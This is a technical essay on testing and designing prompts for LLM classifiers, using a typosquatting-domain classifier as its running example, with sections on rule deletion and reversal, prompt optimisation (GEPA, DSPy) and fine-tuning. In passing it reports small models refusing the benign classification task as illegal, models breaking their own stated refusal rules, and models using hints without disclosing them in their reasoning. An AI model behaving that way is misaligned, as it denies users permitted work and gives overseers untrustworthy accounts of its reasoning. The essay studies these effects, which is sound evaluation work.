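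All five models followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for abstract shapes with a similar amount of visible color. The gap was 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the others. Poor perception doesn't explain the failures, since GPT-5-mini estimated the colored share accurately. People also departed from their stated thresholds, but about equally for objects and shapes. A famous brand name might similarly lead a classifier to ignore a threshold for edit distance.

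Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, found similar gaps between the safety rules models state and what they do. Four models described when they would refuse requests in 45 harmful categories, and then received such requests. Their average consistency with their own rules ranged from 25% for Llama-3.3-70B to 80% for o4-mini, which gave no testable rule for 13 of the categories. In most violations, a model complied after saying it would always refuse.

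### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature a rule names, such as `google.com` and `gogle.com`, which differ by one letter. If the classifier answers False for the first and True for the second, the missing letter changed the verdict. If it gives both the same verdict, the checks for missing letters didn't work as intended on this pair.

Removing the letter has several effects at once, so a changed verdict doesn't show which check the model used. The name is now one edit from a famous domain, fits the pattern for omissions, and matches an example in the prompt. It is also no longer an address the model recognizes as genuine.

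Better pairs can rule out some of these explanations. For example, neither `whatsapp.com` nor `whatsap.com` is among the prompt's own examples. To rule out recognition as well, a developer could add a list of genuine domains to the prompt. They could then test an invented name, such as `velmra.com`, with and without `velmora.com` on the list, so that only the presence of a similar genuine name changes.

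Minimal pairs work best for rules that make definite predictions. Welch's prompt, for example, sets no threshold for edit distance, so no classification of a name three edits from a famous one could show that the model broke the edit-distance instruction.

Even large differences between inputs don't always change a verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B write two responses to each of 493 medical conversations, one meeting a given criterion and one violating it. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of the pairs. Mistral may have written some responses badly, though the researchers checked their quality. The result is also weak evidence about current frontier models, because the judge was a small model from 2024.

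### Rule deletion

In rule deletion, the developer removes one instruction from the prompt, runs the same inputs again, and counts how many verdicts change. For the typosquatting prompt, the developer would delete only the two lines on Levenshtein and Damerau-Levenshtein distance and reclassify the test domains. If no verdict changes, the instruction made no difference on those domains.

The count needs two controls. Identical requests can produce different verdicts, and so can a harmless change of wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that judges changed verdicts when researchers rewrote a policy without altering its meaning. Suppose the developer gets these invented results for 1,000 domains:

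| Compared with the original run | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, second run | 20 |
| Same rules in different words | 34 |
| Edit-distance instruction removed | 36 |

The 36 changes are barely more than the 34 caused by rewording, so this test gives no good evidence that the instruction affected the verdicts. As with a role line, the developer should also count changes in each direction. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, for example, about 1% of random posts became flagged when the reasons for the policy were added to the prompt, and lost the flag when detailed rules were added.

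If no verdicts change in a test, that result applies only to domains like those tested. If the true rate of change is p, the probability of seeing no changes in n independent domains is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a developer who sees no changes in 300 domains can't rule out a rate of about 1%. At that rate, about 21,000 verdicts would change among the 2.1 million new names that DomainLynx processed.

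Deletion can also miss a rule because another rule covers the same cases. `gogle.com` is suspicious under both the edit-distance instruction and the list of typo patterns. A possible set of results is:

| Edit-distance instruction | Typo patterns | Verdict on `gogle.com` |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | True |
| Removed | Present | True |
| Present | Removed | True |
| Removed | Removed | False |

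When either of two parts of a prompt is enough to produce a verdict, removing one alone changes nothing, so both seem to have no effect, but removing both changes the verdict. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a prompt with 12 checks has 66 pairs of checks and 4,096 possible combinations. Another approach is to test a rule on inputs that few other rules cover. For example, `googke.com` replaces the "l" in `google.com` with the key next to it, so it is one edit away but has no look-alike, missing or extra character. The pattern for character substitution might still cover it.

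The model may not need the rule at all. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories swayed models that were meant to decide by fixed rules. Removing the instruction to disregard the stories made little difference, but the remaining rules still said that such stories didn't count. The researchers therefore removed those rules too, and separately varied where the story appeared. They concluded that neither the rules nor the story's position alone explained why the models ignored the stories. Similarly, if Welch's classifier still flagged `gogle.com` with every check removed, the opening description of the task might be enough to make it do so.

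Some instructions have a large effect. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes removing the grading regulation from prompts for marking law essays. GPT-5.4 Pro's average mark rose by 0.87 points, and agreement among three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But deleting a rule also shortens the prompt, which can make a model follow the remaining rules better, so a change in output doesn't always come from losing the rule's content. Replacing the rule with irrelevant text of the same length would help check for this effect.

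### Rule reversal

Rule reversal changes what a rule demands instead of removing it. It can show that a model follows a rule when deleting the rule does not. If the model flags `apple-support.com` both with and without the pattern for deceptive additions, it may be ignoring the pattern, or the pattern may match how it already classifies such domains. If a developer replaces the pattern with a rule that treats such additions as legitimate, a model that follows the new rule should answer False.

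The developer must reverse every part of the prompt that covers the same case, including the separate check for deceptive suffixes. Otherwise the prompt contradicts itself, as happened in some swapped-definition tests, and True is still a reasonable answer. The test also needs a name that the reversal shouldn't affect, such as `gogle.com`. If the model answers False for that name too, it has probably become more lenient in general.

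Reversing the edit-distance instruction is less useful. Even if the prompt said that a small distance indicated a genuine domain, `gogle.com` would still be fake by the other checks. An unchanged verdict wouldn't show whether the model ignored the reversed instruction or gave the other checks more weight.

Small models often fail reversal tests. Bagaria and colleagues reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and kept the responses the same. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict for 16.8% of responses by Gemma and 32.2% by Llama. An unchanged verdict can be correct, because a response that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it.

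Results for other models are mixed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that when a policy changed from strict to lenient, at least 99% of each judge's changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on images that one policy allows and another forbids. Several models recognised the risky content but gave the same verdict under both policies.

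### The case for written reasons

A model's written reasons can be useful even when they aren't faithful. If the classifier flags `duke-energy.com` and names `dukeenergy.com` as the genuine site, an analyst can look up both domains and find the mistake without knowing whether it caused the verdict.

A model's explanations can also help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which one model predicted how another would answer a related question, with and without seeing that model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. But even if explanations are informative on average, a particular one can still leave out something that influenced the answer.

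Reasoning is also harder to fake when the model needs it to reach the answer. Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that required a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4. If letters are numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 2, which stands for option C. Hidden use of these hints fell close to zero for most models, and from 38 percentage points to 5 for GPT-5.5. The models may have been unable to work out the hints silently, or less willing to follow them after reasoning about them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

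This argument applies to edit distance only if the model needs written steps to calculate it. When the hint involved multiplying large numbers, writing out the steps raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, but most other models depended on them. If the reasoning contains no calculation, a weak model probably didn't work out the distance, but a stronger one might have done so without writing it out. Even a complete calculation doesn't prove that the model based its verdict on the result.

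### Verdicts with and without reasons

The choice between a bare verdict and a reasoned one affects both the cost and what a reviewer can check.

| Output | Approximate length | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| True or False only | A token or two | Accuracy, and effects of changing the input or prompt |
| Verdict, then a reason | Tens of tokens | The same, plus facts in the reason, which can't have influenced the verdict |
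| Target, distance and matched check, then the verdict | Tens of tokens | The same, plus facts that may have influenced the verdict |
| Full reasoning, then the verdict | Hundreds or thousands of tokens | The same, plus intermediate steps |

Full reasoning can be slow and use many tokens. In Young's tests, its median length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model, though the exam questions in those tests probably need more reasoning than domain names do. In Welch's experiment, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output took 3,645 seconds, while the ordinary version took 145. The reasoning version also often failed to follow the prompt.

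Minimal pairs, deletion and reversal all work when the model returns only a verdict, and they require extra requests only during testing. Deleting each of 12 checks separately and running each version twice on 1,000 domains takes 24,000 short requests. These tests show which instructions matter across many domains, but they don't produce an explanation of a particular alert for an analyst to read.

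A developer could ask for only a verdict on each domain, then request reasons for the flagged ones. DomainLynx flagged 1.6% of the names it processed, so few would need a second request. The developer would get no reasons for the fakes that the classifier missed. The second request may also produce a different verdict, because the model now reasons before answering. Its explanation would then be for the new verdict rather than the one that triggered the alert.

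## Designing the prompt by trial and error

Developers usually improve a system prompt by running it on some examples, reading the errors, editing the text and running it again. This is quick and often raises the score, but the gain can be luck. Scores shift even when a change in wording keeps the meaning the same, and the best score from many attempts overstates how good the prompt is. Testing the chosen prompt on separate examples corrects that overstatement. Software can also automate the process, which has worked well on some tasks and failed on others.

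### The usual loop

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build applications on language models. The interviewees described a cycle with no clear end, in which someone found a case that failed, a developer added a rule to the prompt, and the team checked whether the rule worked. One had spent two months only adjusting prompts. Most preferred adjusting prompts to fine-tuning because it was faster and cheaper.

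The interviewees judged most prompt edits by impression. In one team, three developers typed in about 100 queries over an hour or two and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Another interviewee could arrange a proper human review only about once a month.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a more orderly version of the loop:

1. Policy experts write a moderation policy and label a small number of examples according to it.
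2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels.
3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the policy where it is ambiguous.

The experts repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied. OpenAI reported that this cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, OpenAI found the method less effective than experienced moderators but more effective than lightly trained ones.

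In this loop, the experts test each new version of the policy on the same examples that led them to rewrite it. Agreement on those examples can therefore rise even if the new version works no better on other posts.

### A recorded case

Few people write down how they arrived at a prompt, but *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff and colleagues, 2024) documents one case. Its lead author, an experienced prompt engineer, recorded 47 steps and about 20 hours of work on a classifier. The classifier had to find posts on an online support forum that showed "entrapment", a feeling of having no way out that helps predict a suicidal crisis. Two trained people had labelled 221 posts. The engineer received 121 for development, and the other 100 were for testing.

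The engineer spent the first ten steps exploring the data and getting the model to return a label at all. The model often gave mental health advice instead, so the engineer switched to another version of GPT-4. The next 32 steps tested prompting techniques, and the table shows some of the development scores. A "worked example" is a labelled post with an explanation of the label that the model wrote after being told whether its own answer was right.

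| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Description and ten labelled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Description, project email, rule on explicit statements, one worked example | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| As above, with ten worked examples and the email pasted twice | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Best prompt without the second copy of the email | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
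| Best prompt with different names in the email | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt with twenty worked examples | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The email, from a professor, explained the project's aims. The engineer accidentally pasted it in twice, and removing the duplicate lowered F1 by 0.08. Replacing the names in it with random ones had the same effect. Using three copies of the background material gave an F1 of 0.47, also worse than the best prompt.

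Some of these differences may be noise. F1 could change by as much as 0.04 when the engineer reran the same prompt, even with settings meant to remove randomness. The engineer also tested the prompts on slightly different sets of posts, because a post used as an example in a prompt could not also be used to test it.

The rule on explicit statements was a more serious problem. Because the model flagged too many posts, the engineer told it to flag only people who said outright that they felt trapped. Clinical experts who read the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly, so the rule was wrong, but it stayed in the best prompt. F1 was also a poor measure of how well the prompt served its purpose, because it gives precision and recall equal weight, and missing a person at risk is probably much worse than a false alarm.

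The engineer finally tried DSPy, a software framework that searches for prompts automatically. It tried different sets of examples over 16 rounds to find the highest F1 on the development posts. The best resulting prompt contained 15 labelled posts and one worked example, and left out both the email and the mistaken rule. On the test posts it reached a recall of 0.952, a precision of 0.385 and an F1 of 0.548, far better than the engineer's own prompts. The only counts that fit these figures are 20 of 21 cases caught and 32 false alarms.

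The comparison isn't quite even, because the search used a different version of GPT-4 and the engineer had slightly edited one of the two automatic prompts before the test. The scores are also imprecise, because there were only 21 positive cases. *The Prompt Report* concludes that automatic search combined with human revision worked best.

### Changes that should make no difference

The duplicated email is an extreme case of a general problem. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, compared prompts that differed only in layout, such as the capital letters in a field name, the punctuation after it or the spacing between fields. They defined the spread of a task as the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst:

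spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

The researchers tested ten sampled prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts for a task was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. Larger models, more examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

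Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one layout, changing the layout gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points in 14% of cases. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume the old prompt is still the best one.

#### How the answers are scored

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many earlier studies compared the probabilities of the permitted answers or searched the output for an exact pattern. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

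On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't always necessary, since on mathematics problems a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

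Individual answers can change even when the average stays stable. When people checked a sample of answers, the result varied across the 12 templates for 27% of the questions. Similarly, reordering a codebook changed 21.2% of predictions but barely affected accuracy.

Restricting Welch's classifier to the outputs True and False would prevent errors in reading the answer, but the prompt's layout could still change the verdict. A developer can estimate how often this happens by testing several layouts of the same rules.

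#### When the labels feed into research

Small shifts matter more when someone draws a further conclusion from the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

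The average rate of wrong conclusions was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. One combination of task and model gave a wrong conclusion half the time despite a weighted F1 of 93%.

Someone who tried enough models and prompts could nearly always produce a false effect or hide a real one. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. The seven best models alone could still produce a false effect in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

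Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in these errors. This is consistent with the other results, because the analysis compared prompts with and without examples, and short prompts with detailed ones. It shows that no general style was much safer, but two prompts of the same style could still lead to opposite conclusions. The analysis also controlled for accuracy, so it leaves out any benefit a better prompt brings by making the labels more accurate, and the whole statistical model explained only 15% of the variation.

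A security team that used Welch's classifier to test whether banks attract more typosquats than shops would face the same risk. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to choose their models and prompts in advance and report the results of every combination. They also found that 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction.

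### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Trying many prompts inflates the best score even if no prompt is better than the others. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts, each truly 90% accurate, and tests them on 100 labelled domains. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best prompt would score about 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points too high, at 95.6%. The normal distribution is an approximation, and an exact calculation with whole numbers of errors gives 5.2 points.

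The real figure is smaller because the developer tests all the prompts on the same domains. A difficult domain such as `duke-energy.com` may fool nearly all of them, which lowers every score together and puts no prompt ahead. Only the domains on which the prompts differ can do that. Let ρ be the correlation between two prompts' results on the same domain, where 1 means they are always right or wrong together. Then the expected excess of the best score is approximately:

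excess ≈ e(N) × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard error of one score, and e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. The table shows the excess in percentage points for 90% accuracy and 100 domains.

| Number of prompts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

With ρ = 0.8, one prompt would be right and the other wrong on an average of 3.6 of the 100 domains when two prompts are compared. The best score among 20 prompts would still be 2.5 points too high, which a developer could easily mistake for real progress. If the prompts differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score tends to find a better prompt, but its score is still too high on average.

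This calculation assumes that the developer wrote all the prompts before seeing any results. Revising a prompt after reading its errors can make the problem worse. For instance, telling the model that `duke-energy.com` is genuine would raise the score by a point without helping on any other domain.

#### Held-out examples

A held-out test set removes this bias. The winning prompt scored well on the first 100 domains partly by luck, but the new domains weren't used to choose it, so its expected score on them is its true accuracy of 90%. A score on 100 new domains can still be a few points too high or too low. If the developer reads the new errors and edits the prompt again, those domains become part of the development set.

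The new examples should also not be close variants of the old ones. If `gogle.com` is in the development set and `gooogle.com` is in the test set, the test partly repeats what the developer has already seen. Keeping all imitations of one brand in the same set avoids this.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) shows how much leakage can matter. An automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt that GPT-5 used to decide whether evidence was hearsay. Correct answers rose from 44 to 47 out of 64 when the test items were held out, and to 61 when the optimiser received feedback on them.

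The same paper counts how individual answers changed. In a test of GPT-4o mini on 42 instruction-following items, an optimised prompt fixed six answers and broke four, which the overall score would show only as a gain of two. When the researchers ran a different prompt twice on the same items without changing it, one answer changed.

A researcher can also calculate how large a gain chance alone would produce and compare it with the actual gain. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) does this for pools of prompts. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best prompt's gain was 2.7 times the gain expected from chance. In another comparison, which used balanced accuracy so that each class counted equally, the best prompt gained 0.7 points, while chance alone would have produced a gain of 0.8. Some of the other prompts in that pool were significantly worse than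 the original.

### Growing the test set along with the prompt

A fixed test set has a different weakness, which is that it may not contain the cases that expose a bad rule. Lee and Kahng built a system that adds such cases while the developer works on the prompt:

1. A language model reads the current prompt and writes inputs that are likely to be difficult or ambiguous under it.
2. The developer marks the classifier's wrong answers and gives a reason for each.
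3. The model writes three similar inputs, and the developer labels them to see whether the reason applies more widely.
4. The model suggests a change to the prompt, which the developer can accept, edit or reject.
5. The software runs the new prompt on every case collected so far and shows the old and new answers side by side.

The third step could prevent a bad fix for `duke-energy.com`. A developer might explain that a hyphen between the words of a company's own name is harmless. If the similar cases included a hyphenated name that an attacker had registered, the developer would see that the rule fails and that the classifier needs ownership records instead.

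Lee and Kahng had 16 people use the system to write moderation rules for a student forum or a restaurant review site. Each person also used a simpler editor with no generated cases or suggestions, with up to ten minutes for each tool. Afterwards they labelled 20 real posts not used in the editing. The classifier's F1 against the person's own labels was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the simpler editor. The full system also produced larger test sets, averaging 14.2 cases instead of 7.9, and a higher share of those cases exposed a failure (52% instead of 27%).

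The study can't show which feature caused the improvement, because the simpler editor lacked several at once. A simulation that used fixed rules in place of human users gives some evidence that the reasons and similar cases helped. One round of revision raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2% with them, but only to 42.8% without them. Over eight rounds, accuracy rose from 40.8% to a peak of 59.1% and then levelled off.

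The growing test set is useful for checking that a new edit doesn't break an earlier fix. But it can't be used to estimate accuracy in live traffic, because each case also shapes the prompt and the set deliberately includes unusually hard cases. The 20 separate posts are needed for that estimate.

### Drafting a policy from web research

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Policy Research, a system that draws its rules from the web instead of from the classifier's errors. It starts from a short definition of a category, such as harassment. A language model writes search queries about gaps in the current draft, extracts rules from the pages it finds, and then removes weak rules and merges duplicates. The software groups the rules into titled sections, which guide the next round of searches. The system ran for three rounds.

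Wu and colleagues tested each policy by having a small model use it to classify posts as safe or unsafe. The table shows the average F1 over five categories.

| Text supplied to the classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Short definition | 0.752 | 0.810 |
| Six labelled examples | 0.707 | 0.741 |
| Policy from OpenAI's general research agent | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Policy from Deep Policy Research | 0.792 | 0.831 |

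The gains were largest for loosely defined categories such as violence, where Llama's F1 rose from 0.658 to 0.717. In two of the ten combinations of model and category, the score was slightly lower than with the short definition.

Web research can't recover rules that exist only inside an organisation. In a second test, on advertisements, GPT-4o used a company's own policy with one section replaced by an automatic one. For exploitative images, the automatic section gave an F1 of 0.908, close to the 0.920 for the section written by experts. For misleading financial claims, it gave only 0.597, compared with 0.833 for the experts' section and 0.500 with no section. Classifying these claims depended on the company's own standards and exact disclaimers.

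Some of the extracted rules were also dubious. One was that messages with sexual content often contain fewer first-person pronouns, which came from a newspaper report about the language of sex offenders. F1 can rise even when the prompt contains such a rule, so a person still has to read the draft. For typosquatting, the same method could probably collect common typo patterns, but the operator would still have to decide whether `apple-support.com` counts.

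### Automatic prompt search

Software can also run the whole trial-and-error process automatically. The developer supplies a starting prompt, labelled examples and a score to maximise. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes DSPy, which optimises the text of a prompt and can use different search methods. One of them, MIPROv2, searches for the best combination of instructions and examples, using a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth trying.

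#### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that is closer to what a human prompt engineer does. A language model reads the errors and rewrites the instructions. For a classifier with a single prompt, the steps are:

1. Divide the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting prompt on every validation example.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
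3. Run it on a small batch from the feedback set. Record the inputs, outputs, reasoning and scores, and any written explanation of the errors.
4. Have a language model read this record and write a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, and return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

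In step 2, GEPA chooses a prompt in an unusual way. It keeps any prompt that gets the best score on at least one validation example, then removes those that another prompt matches or beats on every example. The table shows an invented case with three prompts, where 1 means a correct verdict.

| Validation domain | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gogle.com` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `apple-support.com` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
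| `duke-energy.com` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `whatsapp.com` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 50% |

GEPA drops C, because A is right wherever C is right and also on `duke-energy.com`. It keeps B, which has the same average as C, because only B is right about `apple-support.com`. A has the best score on three domains and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would revise only A and might never get `apple-support.com` right. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

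#### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. They measured effort in rollouts. A rollout is one run on one example, plus its scoring. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
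|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
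| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on five of the six tasks with far fewer rollouts. GRPO led by 6 points on AIME, and GEPA's lead on LiveBench-Math was too small to mean much. Rewriting a prompt can therefore work better than reinforcement learning when rollouts are limited. Reinforcement learning might catch up with more rollouts, since other projects use up to hundreds of thousands. The tasks also don't closely resemble giving a one-word verdict on a domain name.

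GEPA can also run on commercial models whose weights are unavailable. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7.

#### Overfitting

Automatic search is subject to the same selection effect as a human developer's trial and error, and it can try far more prompts. GEPA returns the prompt that scores highest on its validation set, so that score is biased upwards. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this bias by reporting scores on separate test examples. They also found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score to 62.0, which suggests that much of the improvement came from useful instructions rather than quirks of one model.

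The method can also find a model's quirks. When Agrawal and colleagues told GEPA to lower the score without contradicting the task, it inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins between the instructions. GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model had copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. So unlucky wording can still greatly lower a fairly recent model's score, even if the model is not very sensitive to wording on average.

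*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a typical case of overfitting. An optimiser added advice on particular kinds of mathematics problem to a prompt, and accuracy on the training problems rose from 60% to 66.7%. Accuracy on the validation problems was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%.

#### Evaluations from 2026

Later tests of these methods have had mixed results:

- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Manual prompt writing added 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Part of GEPA's gain came from learning the expected answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals. The result comes from one optimisation run, so another run might do better or worse.
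- *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gave several methods few evaluations on a question-answering task. GEPA and an older method, OPRO, returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", unchanged, with scores of about 50%. MIPROv2 produced a longer prompt that scored 47.4%.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 optimisation runs on eight models. Most models improved with at least one method, but the best method differed from model to model.
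- *MAGE* (2026) includes a test in which a fixed prompt for mathematical reasoning scored 70.0% with no optimisation, more than every method that rewrites prompts by reflecting on errors. GEPA averaged 34.0%, though it used a plainer type of prompt. MIPROv2 started from 71.1% and ended at 68.9%, a drop well within the variation between runs.

The failures are partly systematic. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses about 20,000 answers from optimisation runs and finds that the same type of edit can help with one kind of task and hurt with another. A developer should therefore compare an optimised prompt with the original and with a good handwritten one, on examples not used in the optimisation.

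A higher score also doesn't mean that the new instructions are correct. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines a prompt that did especially well on logic puzzles about who is lying. The optimiser had added incorrect instructions, and they improved performance. The prompt engineer's best attempt likewise still contained the mistaken rule about explicit statements. An operator who inherits such a prompt can't assume its text describes how the classifier reaches its verdicts, and would have to delete or reverse individual rules to find out which ones matter.

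## Prompting compared with training

Training usually makes a small language model a better classifier than a prompt alone does, and it makes each verdict cheaper. Much of the gain can come from more consistent answers in the right format rather than from a better ability to tell the categories apart, and Welch's experiment doesn't separate these effects. A model trained on one policy's labels is hard to update when that policy changes, but training on many conflicting policies can produce a model that follows new ones.

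### Welch's experiment

Welch started with more than 500 domains from the website Have I Been Squatted, which pairs look-alike domains with the genuine ones. OpenAI's o3-mini then generated more pairs, first from that list and then from the large US companies in the S&P 500. The final training set had about 2,300 domains. The validation set, built in a similar way, had over 400 domains, including 150 genuine addresses of popular brands.

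Each model trained for 80 steps (updates to its weights) on a single consumer graphics card, with the system prompt in place. Welch reports that the models began to overfit after about 80 steps, but doesn't give the number of examples per step. A model would need about 29 examples per step to see all 2,300 domains once.

The table gives accuracy before and after training. The last column divides the first score by the second.

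| Model | Before | After | Time in seconds | Before ÷ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 92% | 127 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 94% | 143 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 94% | 145 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled 8B | 0% | 81% | 3,645 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 91% | 98% | 167 | 0.93 |

Welch concludes that reliable results require targeted training, that the trained model learns patterns rather than particular domains, and that Phi-4 probably did best because it is the largest.

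### What the scores show

The paper doesn't compare these scores with simple baselines. On this validation set, always answering True would score about 62%, always answering False would score about 38%, and answering at random would score somewhere in between. Scores of 0% and 2% are far too low to come from guessing. To score 2% with valid answers, a model would have to be wrong almost every time, which requires telling the two classes apart as well as a model that is almost always right.

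The refusals and unusable output that Welch describes explain these scores better. The small Llama models ignored the prompt or refused the task as illegal, and the DeepSeek model usually wrote nonsensical analysis. The jump from 2% to 92% therefore came mostly from a model learning to give an answer that software can read. Welch also counts the 3B model among the failures, although its 77% before training is well above the baseline.

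Format could even account for all the other gains. A model's score is the share of its answers that are usable multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If training made every answer usable and left that accuracy unchanged, the last column of the table would be the share of answers that were usable before training, 70% for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Phi-4. Neither figure is implausible, and the paper doesn't report the real shares. Scoring the untrained models again with their output restricted to True and False would show how much training improved their judgment.

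With the prompt alone, Phi-4 scored only 3 points below the trained 3B and 8B Llama models, which is the best evidence against the claim that training is necessary. Training cut Phi-4's errors from about 36 to 8 in 400 domains, too large a drop to be chance. A larger untrained model might have made as few errors, but Welch lacked the hardware to test one.

The experiment has other gaps that the paper doesn't address:

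- The system prompt was present both during training and in the tests, so the scores don't show how much it contributed. A trained model might do as well with a one-line instruction.
- The training and validation fakes came from similar generators, so a model could learn what invented typos look like. The two sets also seem to share brands. IHG supplied training examples, and `ihg-hotels.com` is one of the successes that Welch cites. Chevron, whose genuine domain is in the validation set, belongs to the S&P 500.
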